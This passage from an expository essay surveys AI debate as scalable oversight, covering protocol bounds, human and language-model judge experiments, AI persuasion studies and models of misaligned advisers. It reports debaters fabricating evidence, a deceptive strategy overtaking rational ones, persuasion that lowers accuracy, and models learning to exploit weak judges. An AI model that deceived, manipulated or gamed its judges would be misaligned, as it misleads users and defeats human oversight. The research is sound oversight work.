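Those three researchers also helped develop the 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, which works for the same stable arguments and is simpler. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the end, a human judges the one subclaim that remains.

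Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that a majority would settle the matter. If the majority doesn't support it, at most 49 papers do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, being wrong about one could overturn the result, and his chance could be as low as one in 50. Under the rule, she loses if she makes such an argument, even if it is correct.

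For other kinds of argument, Bob can solve a linear program to find how sensitive the conclusion is and how often to pick each subclaim. The program's optimal value equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate, and he catches a lie in each round with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice has to split her claim five times and ρ is 4, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024 per debate. About 4,700 debates give him a 99% chance of catching her, whereas a full check of five levels with 99 subclaims each would cover about 9.5 billion subclaims.

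These guarantees hold for every question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each prover does best by playing honestly whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice. The referee checks that Alice's answers imply her claim and judges one final subclaim per debate. Honest Alice still has to answer every subclaim correctly and find a stable argument, but honest Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together.

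Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement remains a black box. When every argument for a claim has sensitivity of at least ρ at each of *d* levels, a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 · ρᵈ judgements, or about 1,000 in the example. This count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgement but requires Bob to read everything.

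The classical theorems about interactive proofs, in which a referee questions a single prover, avoid such limits by turning the referee's procedure into polynomials. This requires the procedure's code, which nobody has for human judgement.

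## Human and language-model judges of AI arguments

Experiments test whether debate helps real judges. In the usual design, two copies of a strong language model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks one. Researchers compare this judge's accuracy with that of judges who had no help or who heard only one adviser, a setup they call consultancy. The consultant argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is correct half the time, and in most versions the judge can ask it questions.

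A judge may need help because she lacks information or because she lacks ability. If the question is who stole the ring in a short story she has not read, she cannot work out the answer by thinking. If the question is whether a program in front of her has a bug, she has all the information but may not be able to find the bug. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would need help with the story but not with the program, while the polynomial-time referee may need help with both.

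The early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and in most of them only the debaters could see the whole passage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. On these tasks, judges were not consistently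 more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

### People who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 judges with strong views about COVID-19, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims that experts had already fact-checked against journal articles. In each session, a judge gave a verdict, spent about 11 minutes with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

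| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved the performance of both mainstream and sceptical judges by seven points. The gap between debate and consultancy is large for mainstream judges because consultancy harmed their performance. For sceptical judges, the gap of 4.7 points is not statistically significant.

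A lone consultant strongly influenced the judges. When it argued for the truth, they were right in 84% of sessions. When it argued for the falsehood, they were right in only 37%, although 61% of them had started with the correct answer. A perfect Bayesian who knew that the consultant's side was random would do at least as well on average as she would alone, but the mainstream judges did worse.

The judges also misjudged their own reliability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

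Each of these judges worked through several claims, so one session may have influenced the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each of their 507 participants a single topic. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

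In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But the judges in the debate group started below chance. If debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which is just over half of the improvement. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points and is not clearly better than chance. On a related question that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but that gain is not significant.

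Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' verdicts, weighting each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but they made up just over a quarter of the sample.

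### Language models in the judge's seat

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker language models instead. This often failed in experiments by Carro and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before the debate and 79% after it, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, and a good argument for the wrong side could change more of their correct answers to wrong ones.

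Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After a debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. The debate strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. Three copies deliberating together did no better. A copy in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and an incorrect one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

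*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who lacks ability rather than information. A proposer wrote and defended a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, which was the same model, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

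| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |

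The gains are in macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions.

A large gap in problem-solving skill between judge and debater was not enough for debate to help. Qwen3-4B was 13 points behind its debater and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-35B was 9 points behind and gained 14. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges tested solutions much less often once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as testimony. In complexity theory, the referee is required to carry out the decisive check, but these judges could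 skip it. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs and call their condition a well-supported hypothesis.

They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique produced almost all of the benefit. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that rebuttals matter in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model trains on the verdicts of a weak judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, training worked better if an opponent answered the first debater, and better still if the first debater could reply. With that reply, training with the weak judge worked nearly as well as training with a stronger judge that saw only the opponent's answer. Rebuttals may matter more in training because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and each further turn gives the other side a chance to point them out.

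Some judges may be too weak to follow an adversarial exchange. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. It reports that the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

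### Whether skill in persuasion serves the truth

Debate can work only if a skilled debater gains more from defending the truth than from defending a falsehood. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested this by evolving debating strategies. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. The prompts competed over 20 generations in debates about hidden QuALITY texts. In each generation, the researchers removed the worse half and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One version ranked individual prompts on winning debates, and the other ranked pairs of prompts on leading the judge to the correct answer.

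Strategies that won more debates also made the judge more accurate on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in a run with the smallest model and ten questions. Strategies that evolved to win did at least as well on new questions as those that evolved to help the judge, and their accuracy fell less from the training questions to the new ones. Reedi and colleagues consider this fairly weak evidence that debate leads to the truth. In the run they plot, the style called deception overtook rationality in the last two generations.

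Competition can make results much worse on tasks where the judge sees everything. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked language models to find errors in other models' answers. Different models tend to miss different errors, so an ideal combination of two models would have removed 18% to 77% of the better one's mistakes. But competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone for four of the six pairs they tested. The debaters made up evidence and called sound answers "fundamentally flawed". A cooperative format, in which each side had to quote its evidence and concede good points, did better than a single model on average.

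Chen and colleagues also prove that competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer, so a Bayesian judge is not guaranteed to learn anything. As in cheap talk, neither debater has committed to a signaling scheme, and neither gains by being informative if the judge ignores them both. This argument is weaker when the judge can check a claim, because an honest debater can then win by showing her the opponent's error.

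### AI systems persuading people

A lone persuader faces no opponent who might expose an error. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as a professional fundraising firm's canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

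The AI systems' main advantage was supplying more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The listener's limited time therefore matters. The courtroom judge can spend as long as she likes on a report, but someone receiving a stream of claims in a chat cannot check most of them.

These experiments measured how much people changed their minds or gave, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. A persuader who moves someone ten points towards a false claim scores the same as one who moves them ten points towards a true one. An earlier study in *Science* suggests that people can be persuaded without their beliefs becoming more accurate. Researchers from Oxford and the London School of Economics tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people. Parmy Olson describes the results in a Bloomberg column,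 published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*. Models that focused on facts and information made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. When the researchers told GPT-4 to load its messages with information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

A person who counts arguments instead of checking them will find the less accurate version more convincing. In the model of selective evidence, the doctor who took reports at face value made a similar mistake, but the drug company reported only true facts.

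Persuasion in experiments may also not carry over to everyday life. The participants in the *Science* study were paid to talk to the chatbot, and few people will spend ten minutes with a campaign's bot unprompted. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI systems probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Presenting people with more claims than they have time to inspect falls somewhere between the two.

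### Language models in persuasion games

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts language models into the Kamenica–Gentzkow model. One language model plays the sender and another the receiver, and they communicate in ordinary language. For example, a professor writes a recommendation letter about a student, and an employer decides whether to hire the student. Each side's strategy is a prompt, such as an instruction about how much detail to give. A program plays the prompts against each other, computes an equilibrium among them, looks for a better prompt for each side, adds it and repeats. Li and colleagues report that this procedure reproduces the known solutions of simple persuasion problems and also finds effective strategies in longer conversations.

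Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a sender by reinforcement learning to move a receiver's opinion on controversial claims. A model with only 3 billion parameters learned to persuade about as well as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Their receiver knows the prior and sees the message but, unlike the Bayesian receiver, does not know what the sender would have written in other states, so it cannot compute what the message is worth as evidence. The classical optimum therefore does not limit what the sender can gain. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and report that the receiver changed its opinion in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, which is a much weaker standard than ideal updating.

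People depart from it in systematic ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use several equations for these departures, including the belief that stays too close to the prior, like the sceptical judge's. Another, due to the economist David Grether, is:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

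where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. A person with α below 1 neglects base rates, and one with β below 1 makes too little of evidence.

In the courtroom example, the prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7. A judge who neglects base rates, with α = ½, treats those odds as about 0.65, so a report convinces her if it is at least 1.53 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. Out of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor can then incriminate all 30 who are guilty and 46 of the 70 who are innocent. He wins 76 convictions, compared with 60 from a Bayesian judge. She is right about only 54 defendants, compared with 70 if she ignored him. If she instead underweights evidence, he has to be more honest, as he was with the sceptical judge.

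Cheng and colleagues asked language models to follow such equations while reading evidence from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Large models could do this approximately when prompted, but small ones could not until reinforcement learning cut their errors by 26.5% on settings they had not trained on. Without instructions, the models followed Bayes' rule fairly closely, which makes them poor stand-ins for people. The judges that Rahman and colleagues built to mimic their human participants were also too accurate. With debate, they were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

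A sender can also train against such simulations. Small models that trained against several kinds of biased receiver shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that trained only against a Bayesian receiver, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

### Several advisers with different goals

Users may soon rely on AI advisers whose makers have their own goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when a user can get good advice even though every adviser is misaligned with her. Suppose a doctor consults AI systems built by two drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If one company's gain from a sale is the other's loss, averaging their goals cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's goal.

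The general condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. For every action *a* and state *y*,

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*,*y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*,*y*)| ≤ ε,

where *U*ᵢ is the payoff of adviser *i*, *u* is the user's payoff, the weights *w*ᵢ are not negative and *c* is any constant. No single adviser has to be close to the user.

To see why competition helps, suppose there are 100 patients, and drug A is right for 50 of them and drug B for the other 50. The doctor and the two companies each gain 1 for every patient who gets the right drug. Each company also gains ½ when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses ½ when she prescribes the other. If both advisers say nothing useful and she prescribes A to everyone, 50 patients get the right drug, company A gets 100, and company B gets 0. If B's adviser instead tells her the truth about every patient,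 all 100 get the right drug, and each company gets 100. Company B is better off telling the truth, so it is not an equilibrium for both advisers to say nothing useful.

The same argument works in general if any one adviser could lead the user to her best action. If she does worse, the weighted sum of the advisers' payoffs is also lower than it could be, so at least one of them would gain by telling her what she needs to know. Collina and colleagues conclude that in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

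This result assumes that the user is an ideal Bayesian who knows how each adviser would continue any conversation. Collina and colleagues also consider a less capable user, who honestly reports how good each action looks to her after every round and then chooses with random noise, like the receivers in the quantal response model. She still does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could teach her roughly what every action is worth. In a third version, she tests the advisers and uses only the one that serves her best on average. This guarantee needs no further assumption about what the advisers know, because she picks whichever adviser offers the ideal service, and the outcome is the same regardless of which one it is.

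Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition on goals is plausible. A language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then used 100 reworded versions of the prompt, as imperfect copies of the human's values, to rate the same scenarios. The best weighted combination of these ratings was much closer to the original ratings than those from any single version. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. They also simulated, without human participants, a simplified version of the game in which the user picks one adviser, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts.

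Averaging removes biases only when they point in different directions. If every company wants its users to spend more money, every weighted combination of their goals favors more spending. The condition also fails for two debaters who care only about winning. One wants the judge to say yes and the other wants her to say no, whatever the truth is, so no combination of their goals rewards a correct verdict. The advisers in this model have to care at least a little about the result, so debate has to get its value from the judge's ability to check arguments instead.

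### How much one misaligned adviser can teach

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, by Eric Yachbes and Éva Tardos, bounds what a user can still gain from an adviser who has no competitors. The user answers a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The adviser knows the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. He commits to a signaling scheme, and she updates on his signals as a perfect Bayesian. The courtroom example is the case of a single question.

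Suppose a judge must answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 30%. Without advice, she answers no to everything and gets 70 right on average. Count one point for each question she gets right and one point for each yes she says. A question can earn at most one point if the true answer is no and two if it is yes, so her total is at most 130 on average. The more often the adviser gets her to say yes, the lower the limit on how many questions she can get right.

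He can always get her to say yes to 51 questions on average. He draws a second, fictitious list of answers from the prior and shows her both lists without telling her which is real. She thinks each is equally likely to be real, so she is willing to say yes to any question marked yes on either list. His best scheme gets at least as many yeses, so she gets at most 130 − 51 = 79 right.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that, for any prior, the receiver can get at most halfway from her unaided score to a perfect one (from 70 to 85 here), and never more than 3/2 of her unaided score. If the questions are independent, she gains nothing and stays at 70, like the judge in the courtroom. Related questions can help her because the sender may be unable to mislead her about one without informing her about another. In an example with six questions, she gets 39/31 of her unaided score, a gain of about 26%.

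These results, like the ones about competing advisers, assume that the user has correct beliefs. The noisy user in the model by Collina and colleagues may choose badly, but she still learns roughly what each action is worth. In the experiments, however, many people began with false beliefs, and none could have known how a language model would have argued in a different state of the world. Most importantly, a consultant could talk them out of a correct belief. Neither theory covers such users, so neither guarantees that they will score even as well as they would unaided.
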